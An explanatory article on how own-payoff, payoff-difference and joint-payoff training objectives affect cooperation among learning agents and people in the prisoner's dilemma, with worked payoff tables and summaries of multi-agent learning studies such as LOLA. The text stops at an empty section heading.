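# How the training objective shapes cooperation in game-playing learning agents: own payoff, payoff difference or joint payoff

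## What are the three objectives, and in what kind of game do they differ?

In multi-agent learning, two or more programs improve by trial and error in a shared environment, where the best behavior for one depends on what the others do. Whoever trains such a program must choose which number the training should increase. In a two-player game, the obvious candidates are the program's own score, its lead over the other player, and the sum of their scores. The choice matters in a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

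### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Game theorists label these payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0), and call any game with T > R > P > S a prisoner's dilemma. Some also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here, 3 against 2.5), so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

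Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. People do not reliably defect. In an exercise on a University of British Columbia page, *Prisoner's dilemma*, 28 players faced these payoffs for a single round, and 53.6 percent of them cooperated.

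The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it one hundred times in a row to see whether players would learn to reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round, the only such pair is mutual defection. The colleagues did not always defect, but John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that this showed little about the single-round game because playing a hundred rounds is a different game.

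In a single-round game, a player's move cannot affect how the other player treats it. Over many rounds, each player can reward the other's cooperation and punish its defection, so a defection that gains 2 points now may lose more later. If both players know that round 100 is the last, however, both should defect in it, as they would in a single-round game. Their moves in round 99 then cannot change what happens in round 100, so both should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires a known last round. Nash observed that a game with a constant chance of stopping after each round is equivalent to an endless game in which later payoffs count for less. In such a game, if later payoffs still count for enough, two players can sustain cooperation by each threatening to defect forever after the other's first defection.

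Three simple strategies recur in research on the repeated game. *Always-cooperate* and *always-defect* never change their move, whatever the partner does. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. It is a reciprocal strategy, one that cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors.

In the 1960s the psychologists Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, had people play against tit-for-tat, always-defect and always-cooperate. Participants thought they were playing another person, but a prearranged program chose the moves. They were told to make as much money as they could. Over thirty rounds they generally cooperated most with tit-for-tat and least with always-defect, and in most versions of the game they exploited always-cooperate. Keiffer and Deutsch suggested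 that tit-for-tat gave people the most information, since it rewarded each cooperative choice and punished each defection. The groups were small, with six players or teams for each combination of strategy and game version, but the result is consistent with the reasoning that, in a repeated game, a player who wants money has a reason to cooperate only if the partner's later moves depend on it.

### What a learning agent is

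A learning agent develops its strategy through training, which adjusts its *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed. If an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma remembers only the last round, its policy can be written as five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. In tit-for-tat, the probability is 1 in the opening round and after the two outcomes in which the partner cooperated, and 0 after the other two. In always-defect, all five probabilities are 0.

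A policy can be adjusted in several ways. An evolutionary method scores a whole population of policies, copies the best with small random changes, and discards the rest. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each move, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that have led to more reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual target as the expected sum of all rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. This factor has the same effect as Nash's chance of stopping. Fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already produce text, and the policy is stored in the model's many internal parameters instead of a five-entry table.

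Each of these methods trains an agent to increase a number, called the *training objective*. The *evaluation score*, used to judge the agent after training, may be a different number. For example, a researcher can train an agent to maximize its lead, then enter it in a tournament that ranks players by total points, or count how often both players cooperate. Comparing agents trained on different objectives requires a separate measure, because a joint payoff of 23 points and a lead of 5 points are different quantities.

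### One formula with a partner weight

A single formula covers all three objectives:

objective = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The number w is the *partner weight*. With w = 0, the partner's points don't count, which gives the **own-payoff objective**. With w = −1, every point for the partner counts as a point lost, which gives the **payoff-difference objective**. With w = 1, a point counts the same whoever gets it, which gives the **joint-payoff objective**. Values in between are also possible. At w = 0.5, two points for the partner count as much as one point for the agent itself.

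The table shows the formula's values for ten-round matches between the simple strategies, calculated for the agent named first. That agent's own score is also its value under the own-payoff objective.

| Agent and partner | Own payoff (w = 0) | Partner's score | Payoff difference (w = −1) | Joint payoff (w = 1) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
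| Always-defect, tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 5 |
| Always-defect, always-cooperate | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always-cooperate, always-defect | 0 | 50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always-defect, always-defect | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In a ten-round match against tit-for-tat, always-defect earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. Its total of 14 is less than half of what steady cooperation would have earned, but it finishes 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat, whereas steady cooperation would have tied. Always-defect is therefore the better strategy of the two when the objective is payoff difference, but the worse one when it is own payoff.

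The last column is for a fourth objective, which is easy to confuse with payoff difference. A **fairness objective** rewards an agent for shrinking the absolute gap between the two scores, whichever player is ahead. The payoff-difference objective rewards a gap in the agent's favor. Both reward an agent that is behind for catching up, but once the scores are level, only the payoff-difference objective rewards it for pulling ahead. Neither objective depends on the total number of points, so both give a score of zero to ten rounds of mutual defection and to ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

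No value of w produces the fairness objective, which scores mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, and scores exploiting the partner and being exploited as equally bad. The first condition requires 3 + 3w = 1 + w, which holds only at w = −1. But at that value, exploiting the partner scores 5 and being exploited scores −5.

### Where the objectives come apart

The three objectives differ only in some games. Du and colleagues sort multi-agent problems into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings. In cooperative settings, all agents receive one common reward. In competitive settings, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

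Under a common reward, the partner's payoff equals the agent's own, so the formula reduces to (1 + w) × own payoff. Own payoff and joint payoff then rank every outcome identically, while the payoff difference is always zero and provides no training signal. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, the partner's payoff is the agent's own with the sign reversed, so the formula becomes (1 − w) × own payoff. Own payoff and payoff difference then rank outcomes identically, and the joint payoff is always zero.

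The three objectives can all favor different behavior only in mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The two payoffs in a round of that game can add up to 2, 5 or 6, so an agent can try to raise the joint payoff as well as outscore the other player.

### Where the contrast comes from

Psychologists gave human players the same aims long before. In *Trust and suspicion*, Deutsch (1958) reported an experiment in which people played the same prisoner's dilemma under three sets of spoken instructions. According to Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa in *Trust*, Deutsch encouraged the cooperative group to treat the other person's welfare as equal in importance to their own, the individualistic group to care only about their own, and the competitive group to do well and to do better than the other person. In the cooperative group, 89 percent made the trusting choice, which in this game means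 cooperating, compared with 12.5 percent in the competitive group. Deutsch expected individualistic players to fall in between, cooperating if they knew how the other person would play.

The gap is very large, but it can't be attributed to the change in w alone. The paper reports no check that people adopted the aims they were given. The competitive instruction also combined two aims, own payoff and the lead over the other player, and a player who weights them equally ranks outcomes as w = −½ does. An instruction to cooperate may also change what people expect from the other player, as well as what they want. A programmer can set w exactly for one agent without changing its partner, which is a cleaner manipulation than any Deutsch had available.

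Psychologists later used these aims to describe people. *Social value orientation* is a person's preference for how to divide money or other goods between themselves and someone else. *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Pulford, Krockow and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to David Messick and Charles McClintock, whose first experiment tried to induce the aims rather than measure them. They called the other player a "partner" or an "opponent", and displayed the running scores to draw attention to own, joint or relative payoff. Most later work used questionnaires instead. One item, reproduced in *Social Value Orientation and Endorsement of Horizontal and Vertical Individualism and Collectivism*, offers 510 points for each person, or 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 510 for oneself and 110 for the other. The first option has the largest total (1,020), the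 second gives the chooser the most points, and the third gives the chooser the biggest lead (400) but 50 fewer points than the second. Pulford and colleagues cite figures from several countries showing that about 57 percent of people are predominantly cooperative, 27 percent individualistic and 16 percent competitive.

The even split in that item also has the smallest gap, so someone who wants a large total and someone who wants equality will both pick it. Psychologists often don't separate these two aims. Van Lange and colleagues define "prosocial" people as those who tend both to raise outcomes for everyone and to reduce differences between them. The aims must be separated when training an agent, because the fairness objective is satisfied even if both players end up with nothing.

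### Why the objective matters when the rules do not change

The rules of a game determine how many points each player gets for each pair of moves, but not how a player ranks the results. An agent with w = 1 and an agent with w = −1 can use the same 5, 3, 1, 0 payoff table, but when predicting their behavior we should treat them as playing two different games, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to the first agent and 0 to the second.

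Experiments on people suggest that the aim players are given can matter more than the stakes. Gibbs (1982), in *Sex and communication effects in a mixed-motive game*, reviews a prisoner's dilemma study by Radlow and colleagues in which playing for real instead of imaginary money somewhat increased cooperation, but whether the instructions were cooperative or competitive mattered more. Players given no aim may not simply pursue their own payoff. Pulford and colleagues tested this with the Centipede game, in which two people take turns either to stop or to pass, and each pass costs the mover a little and benefits the other player more. They played for real money and changed partners after every round. People who received no instruction about aims stopped earlier than cooperative players would. They played significantly differently from people told to pursue their own payoff, and most like people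 told to compete.

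## What does each objective ask an agent to do?

Replacing the points in the payoff table with their values under an objective shows which move that objective rewards. If the agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of w, mutual cooperation is worth R + wR, cooperating with a defector is worth S + wT, defecting on a cooperator is worth T + wS, and mutual defection is worth P + wP. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the same table to model people who care about each other's payoffs.

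### A single round

| Agent's move, partner's move | Own payoff (w = 0) | Payoff difference (w = −1) | Joint payoff (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the own-payoff objective, the values are the original points, so defection is still *dominant*, meaning it is the better move whatever the partner does.

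Defection is also dominant under the payoff-difference objective, where it raises an agent's score by 5 whether the other agent cooperates or defects. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so two agents trained on this objective lose nothing under it when they both defect, and the game is no longer a dilemma for them.

Under the joint-payoff objective, cooperation is dominant. It adds 1 to the joint payoff against a cooperator (6 instead of 5) and 3 against a defector (5 instead of 2). The increase is larger against a defector because the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, whereas against a cooperator the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3.

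In every row, the own payoff is the average of the other two values. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) uses this fact to split any two-player game into a game in which both players receive half the total and a zero-sum game in which each player receives half of its lead over the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first game favors cooperation by 0.5 points against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector, while the zero-sum game favors defection by 2.5 points in both cases. Adding the two games together gives defection the advantages of 2 points and 1 point that it has under own payoff.

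The same split works for any partner weight w. The objective equals (1 + w)/2 times the joint payoff plus (1 − w)/2 times the payoff difference, so raising w shifts weight from the competitive part of the game to the shared part.

### The weights at which the best move changes

Somewhere between w = 0 and w = 1, the best move switches from defection to cooperation. Cooperating always costs the agent something and gives the partner something, so it is the better move when w times the partner's gain exceeds the agent's cost. The cost and the gain depend on what the partner does:

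- Against a cooperator, the agent gives up T − R = 2 and the partner gains R − S = 3. Cooperation is better when w > (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.
- Against a defector, the agent gives up P − S = 1 and the partner gains T − P = 4. Cooperation is better when w > (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4.

Defection is therefore dominant when w is below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant when w is above 2/3. The joint-payoff objective sets w = 1, which is well above both thresholds. If T + S exceeded 2R, however, the threshold against a cooperator would be above 1.

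When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. At w = 1/2, for example, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating with one is worth 4.5, while cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 and defecting on one is worth 1.5. The agent will give up 1 point to give a defector 4, but won't give up 2 points to give a cooperator 3. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) calls players with such weights "conditional defectors", because they cooperate with the selfish and defect on altruists.

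When two agents with w = 1/2 meet, the game has two Nash equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, giving the defector 5 points and the cooperator none. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, and each cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w) by Hashidate's formula. This probability is 2/3 at w = 1/2 and rises from 0 to 1 across the middle range of w. In this game, no value of w makes it best in a single round to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, so raising w in small steps does not produce tit-for-tat-like behavior between defection and cooperation.

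Other payoffs do allow this. If T − R is smaller than P − S, the thresholds come in the opposite order, and an agent with a weight between them does best by matching its partner's move. Salahshour and Couzin kept T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 and varied R, so the order reverses when R rises above 4. At R = 4.5, the threshold is 1/9 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector, and agents with weights between the two cooperate conditionally. In their simulations, players knew each other's weights, played an equilibrium of the weighted game, and reproduced according to the actual points they earned. Cooperation evolved when R was above 4.

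Two conditional cooperators can still end up defecting, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria between them. Hashidate finds that both outcomes are also possible when players are unsure how altruistic the other is. Even with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are, everyone may cooperate or no one may.

In the *donation game*, a simpler version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses c points and its partner gains b, whatever the partner does. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both thresholds equal c/b, so the middle range disappears. If the helper loses 1 point and the partner gains 3, an agent should help when w exceeds 1/3.

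Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested this threshold on learning agents. They gave each of 64 agents a different string of six simulated genes and set the partner weight to the fraction of genes that two agents shared. The condition for cooperating then becomes Hamilton's rule from biology, under which helping a relative can spread if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. The agents learned by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. They could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes. Cooperation appeared at about the weight predicted by the rule for each of three cost-benefit ratios, and without the partner weight all agents defected. However, the agents valued only the immediate reward and had no memory of past moves.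 The experiment therefore confirms that simple learners find the dominant move of the altered table, but it did not test what happens when a partner can retaliate.

### Other ways of writing the weight

Published weights are not always comparable, because researchers write the objective differently. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, start from a mixture of own payoff and total payoff, which for two players reduces to the formula used here. Salahshour and Couzin mix own payoff with the partner's payoff, so a weight of one half already means joint payoff. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the total payoff to the agent's own payoff.

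| Form of the objective | Partner weight w | Value at w = 1/4 | Value at w = 2/3 | Value at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own + w × partner's | w | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (1 − α) × own + α × total (Xu and colleagues) | α | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (1 − δ) × own + δ × partner's (Salahshour and Couzin) | δ/(1 − δ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| own + α × total (Apt and Schäfer) | α/(1 + α) | 1/3 | 2 | no finite value |

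Apt and Schäfer's *selfishness level* gives an independent check on the threshold of 2/3. It is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes some outcome with the highest total a Nash equilibrium. Here it equals what a player gains by deviating from that outcome divided by what the group loses. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. Adding twice the total to a player's own payoff counts that payoff three times and the partner's twice, which is a partner weight of 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

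### Ten rounds against three fixed strategies

In a repeated game, the best plan may differ from the best single move. The next table compares three plans for a ten-round match: always cooperating, defecting only in the last round, and always defecting. Bold type marks the best plan for each pairing of objective and partner.

| Partner | Agent's plan | Own payoff | Partner's score | Payoff difference | Joint payoff |
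|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate throughout | 30 | 30 | 0 | **60** |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect only in round 10 | **32** | 27 | **5** | 59 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 14 | 9 | **5** | 23 |
| Always-cooperate | Cooperate throughout | 30 | 30 | 0 | **60** |
| Always-cooperate | Defect only in round 10 | 32 | 27 | 5 | 59 |
| Always-cooperate | Always defect | **50** | 0 | **50** | 50 |
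| Always-defect | Cooperate throughout | 0 | 50 | −50 | **50** |
| Always-defect | Defect only in round 10 | 1 | 46 | −45 | 47 |
| Always-defect | Always defect | **10** | 10 | **0** | 20 |

Under own payoff, the best plan depends on the partner. Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. This earns 32 points, and no other plan earns more, because an earlier defection gains 2 points at once and loses more than 2 afterward. Against the two strategies that never respond, always defecting is best.

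The payoff-difference objective gives an agent no reason to cooperate, even with tit-for-tat. Defecting only in the last round and defecting in every round both produce a lead of 5, though the first plan earns the agent 32 points and the second only 14. The final lead depends only on the agent's last move: the agent finishes 5 points ahead if it defects and level if it cooperates. This is because it gains 5 points on tit-for-tat when it switches from cooperation to defection, and loses them when it switches back, since tit-for-tat is still copying the earlier defection. Always defecting is among the best plans against all three partners, and it can never leave an agent behind, however long the match lasts.

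Under joint payoff, cooperating throughout is the best strategy against all three partners, even the one that defects every time. Against that partner, the agent scores 0 and its partner scores 50, so the joint payoff is 50, much higher than the 20 from a 10–10 draw. Xu and colleagues criticize the sum of payoffs because it ignores who gets what. They point out that, taken strictly, it could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, since the stranger gains more than the donor loses.

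McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, observed the same problem in simulated learners. When they paired an agent that valued only the joint payoff with one that valued only its own, the first tended to cooperate unconditionally and the second defected. The constant defector in the table is therefore a realistic partner, because an own-payoff learner earns more by always defecting when its partner never retaliates.

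Still, a joint-payoff agent should sometimes defect in a repeated game. For example, a partner might defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on only if the agent also defected in round 1. With this partner, cooperating throughout yields a joint payoff of 50 over ten rounds. Defecting once and then cooperating yields 2 points in the first round and 6 in each of the other nine, or 56 in all. So although cooperation is the dominant move in a single round under joint payoff, unconditional cooperation is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, because defecting can raise the total joint payoff by changing what the partner does later.

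### Why an objective amounts to a different game

Each value in the ten-round table is a sum of values from the single-round table. For example, when an agent always defects against tit-for-tat, it defects against a cooperating opponent in the first round, and both players defect in the other nine. The agent's total is 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 under own payoff, 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 under joint payoff, and 5 + 9 × 0 = 5 under payoff difference.

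McAvoy and colleagues proved the general result behind this arithmetic. Maximizing a weighted sum of both players' payoffs is equivalent to maximizing one's own payoff in a game where each payoff is that weighted sum. They worked with repeated games in which both players remember only the last round and later rounds count for less. The two players' strategies together determine what share of the match they spend in each of the four outcomes. A player's score is the sum of the four payoffs, each multiplied by its outcome's share, so taking the weighted sum of the players' payoffs in each outcome gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of their final scores.

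Because of this equivalence, a joint-payoff agent can be analysed as an ordinary selfish learner in a game with payoffs of 6, 5, 5 and 2. McAvoy and colleagues use this to show when such a learner can get stuck. If all five of its cooperation probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, some small change to them will raise the joint payoff, unless all four outcomes have the same total. A learner trained on its own payoff can also find an improvement from such a position, unless its partner's strategy fixes the learner's score whatever the learner does.

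Changing an agent's objective changes only the payoffs that agent plays for. When a joint-payoff agent meets an own-payoff agent, the first values the outcome at 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if both defect. The second still plays for its own payoffs, which are 3 if both cooperate, 0 if it alone cooperates, 5 if it alone defects and 1 if both defect. Cooperation is therefore dominant for the joint-payoff agent and defection for the own-payoff agent.

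The equivalence also does not extend to the fairness objective, which depends on the absolute gap between the final scores. If two players take turns exploiting each other for ten rounds, each finishes with 25 points, so the final gap is 0 although the gap in every round was 5. A table that subtracted 5 for each exploitation, by either player, would correctly score a one-sided match at −50, but it would also score this even match at −50 instead of 0.

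### Pairings, and a dilemma for designers

Some agents choose without regard to what happened before, either because they play only one round or because their policies have no memory. Training such an agent on one of the three objectives should lead it to the dominant move in that objective's table. Own-payoff and payoff-difference agents should therefore defect, and joint-payoff agents should cooperate. The table gives the points per round for each pairing, with the row agent's points first.

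| | Own payoff | Payoff difference | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Payoff difference** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Joint payoff** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

In this setting, the own-payoff and payoff-difference agents make the same move against everyone, so an observer could not tell them apart. The joint-payoff agent does well with a partner trained the same way but gets nothing from anyone else.

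Suppose two designers each build an agent and want it to earn as many points as possible. Each can train the agent on own payoff or joint payoff. If both choose joint payoff, each agent gets 3 points per round. If both choose own payoff, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the own-payoff agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, with "train on joint payoff" in place of "cooperate". Each designer does better by choosing own payoff, whatever the other designer chooses, but both would do better if both chose joint payoff than if both chose own payoff. A single designer who controls both agents and wants the highest total does not face this dilemma, because they can choose joint payoff for both.

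*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyzes a similar problem among people who use learning agents. In its "meta-game", users decide what to tell their agents to maximize, and the agents then play the actual game. In one example, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, at a cost of 1/2 per unit. If both firms report this cost truthfully to their agents, each earns a profit of 1/36. But a firm can gain by understating its cost, because its agent then produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, they end up reporting a cost of 2/5, their agents overproduce, and each firm's profit falls to 1/50. Kolumbus and Nisan call this "a sort of a prisoners' dilemma".

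In another of their examples, misreporting leaves both users better off than honesty would, because one agent's altered goal changes what the other agent learns to do. The designers' dilemma above depends on the other agent not responding in this way. McAvoy and colleagues found a similar dependence when they compared selfish learning with a rule under which an agent pursues joint payoff when the scores are close and fairness when they are not. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the choice between the two rules was a prisoner's dilemma if the agents had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies, but not if they had many more.

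Showing the other side that an agent will cooperate does not always resolve the dilemma. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a single round in which people choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and see each other's choice before acting. Some people are selfish, while others get enough extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation to cooperate if they expect the same in return. The visible commitment reassures the second group, and cooperation can occur even where such people are too rare to sustain it on their own. But a selfish person can defect against the committed AI and earn 5 instead of 3.

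In Ao and Wu's model, selfish people therefore earn more and become more common over time, until nobody chooses the cooperative AI. This can change if people may refuse to play after seeing which AI the other person chose. In one equilibrium, everyone, selfish or not, uses the cooperative AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't, but other equilibria still favor selfish people.

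## When do agents trained on their own payoff cooperate?

When two agents are each trained to maximize their own payoff with the simplest training method, they usually don't end up cooperating. They could, because such an agent does best by cooperating with a partner that plays tit-for-tat, at least until the last round.

### Why two independent learners slide into defection

The simplest method is *independent learning*, in which each agent improves its own objective and treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose two such agents start out cooperating at random half the time, whatever happened before. Each averages 2.25 points per round, the mean of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Training then proceeds as follows:

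1. Each agent compares its options against the partner's current policy. The partner cooperates half the time regardless, so always defecting would earn an average of 3 points per round and always cooperating would earn 1.5.
2. Both agents shift toward defection. Each change would have paid off against a partner that stayed the same, but the partner has changed too. Once both always defect, each gets 1 point.
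3. Neither agent can now improve alone. Cooperating with a constant defector earns 0 instead of 1, so further updates only reinforce defection.

Real training moves in small steps, so the slide is gradual, but each step has the same flaw.

A partner that reciprocates can stop the slide if it reciprocates strongly enough. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out how strongly for the donation game, with a cost of c and a benefit of b. Let q be the partner's probability of cooperating after a defection, and let r be how much more likely it is to cooperate after a cooperation. If the agent cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the partner cooperates in a fraction q + rx, and the agent's average payoff is

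b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x

Cooperating more often therefore raises an agent's own payoff only if r is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the partner's probability of cooperating after a cooperation must exceed its probability of cooperating after a defection by more than 1/3. If these two probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the difference is large enough only 2/9 of the time. Most untrained agents thus learn to cooperate less, and as they stop reciprocating, their partners have less reason to cooperate too.

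In the formula, r describes how the partner's current policy responds to the learner's moves. An independent learner takes this response into account but ignores that its own behavior will change r, because the partner is learning too.

An early study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), tested Q-learning agents. *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games* (Crandall and Goodrich) reports that these agents learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat but did poorly with each other, and that Sandholm and Crites attributed the poor results to both agents changing at once.

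Crandall and Goodrich found the same pattern in a version of the game where two agents cross a small grid through gates, which a defecting agent can close on the other agent. One learner credited each choice with the average reward of the current and following rounds. It learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but two copies of it settled on mutual defection after an average of 170 rounds. A simpler learner that counted only the current round's reward defected even against tit-for-tat.

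Foerster and colleagues repeated the experiment with gradient methods in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Each agent computes which small change to its cooperation probabilities would raise its payoff fastest, and makes that change. Pairs of independent learners ended up defecting after every outcome of the previous round. They also defected when they estimated the best change from sampled play, a method known as policy gradient.

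### Training against a varied set of fixed opponents

Training against opponents that do not learn can prevent the slide. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained agents for total score against a library of more than 170 strategies, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents included lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines, and most of the training used evolutionary methods.

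Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with matches of 200 rounds, and repeated it 50,000 times. The eleven strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained. The best was a 64-entry lookup table whose move depended on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points per round, just under the 3 points each player earns when both always cooperate.

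The top scorers never defected first, but they retaliated quickly. They did not cooperate out of concern for the other player, as one of the simpler trained policies shows. This policy, which remembered only the last round, always cooperated after mutual cooperation and cooperated 52 percent of the time after a partner defected on it. It never cooperated after successfully exploiting a partner, so it kept defecting for as long as the partner kept cooperating.

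High scores did not come from winning matches. The best lookup table won about 48 of its 175 matches by outscoring its opponent. None of the fifteen highest scorers ever won more than 60. Always-defect won about 162 but was not among those fifteen.

The second step of the slide doesn't happen with fixed opponents, because the partner stays the same. Fixed opponents lead to cooperation only if enough of them reciprocate, as many strategies in this library do. The result is also specific to this library. The trained agents faced many of the same strategies in the tournament as in training, and Harper and colleagues excluded strategies that use knowledge of the match length to defect in the last round. None of the opponents adapted from one match to the next, so the tournament does not show how the trained agents would fare against other learners.

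### Training that takes the partner's learning into account

*Learning-aware training*, also called opponent shaping, addresses the flaw in independent learning by accounting for how the agent's behavior changes what its partner learns. The best-known method is Foerster and colleagues' LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's payoff when the two policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

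V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step that the partner would take next if it were an independent learner. As Zhao and colleagues stress in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA treats Δθ₂ as something that depends on θ₁. If the first agent becomes more likely to punish defection, the partner's next step will be toward cooperation, and this raises the first agent's payoff. An independent learner gets no credit for that benefit, so it has much less reason to start punishing.

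A LOLA agent still maximizes only its own payoff, but in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, most pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. With payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for independent learners. Lee, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) and got −1.04 and −1.98.

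LOLA requires the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them, and assumes a particular learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) removes both requirements. Its agent remembers a long series of matches, during which the partner updates its policy several times, and trains on its own total reward over the series. It can therefore learn that a move in one match affects how the partner plays in the next. Because the partner learns from a batch of matches played in parallel, each move has only a small effect, so the training method adds these effects together instead of averaging them away.

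Meulemans and colleagues used a simple version of the game, in which they could calculate payoffs exactly, to find out when learning-aware agents cooperate. Their results depended on who trained with whom:

- Against independent learners, a learning-aware agent learned *extortion*. It responded to the partner's moves in a way that made cooperation the partner's best option, but kept most of the gains for itself.
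- When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Each faced a partner that made cooperation pay, and neither could push the other around as easily as an independent learner.
- In a mixed group of independent and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other, even if they started out always defecting.
- In a group with only learning-aware agents, they could not escape mutual defection. They no longer saw any partner learning from one match to the next, so they had no chance to discover that punishment and reward can teach a partner to cooperate.

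The same analysis explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few of their partner's learning steps ahead. Over so few steps, the partner each agent imagines still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent. When the agents look many steps ahead, the imagined partner becomes an ordinary independent learner, so both agents try to extort each other and score poorly.

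The evidence is weaker outside the exact calculations. Meulemans and colleagues also reported cooperation in mixed groups when neural-network agents learned from sampled play. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method, for which no code was available, and reproduced its results against independent learners but not the cooperation in mixed groups. Their version recovered 3.5 percent of that effect, below the 50 percent they had set as the threshold for a successful replication.

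### A learned learning rule

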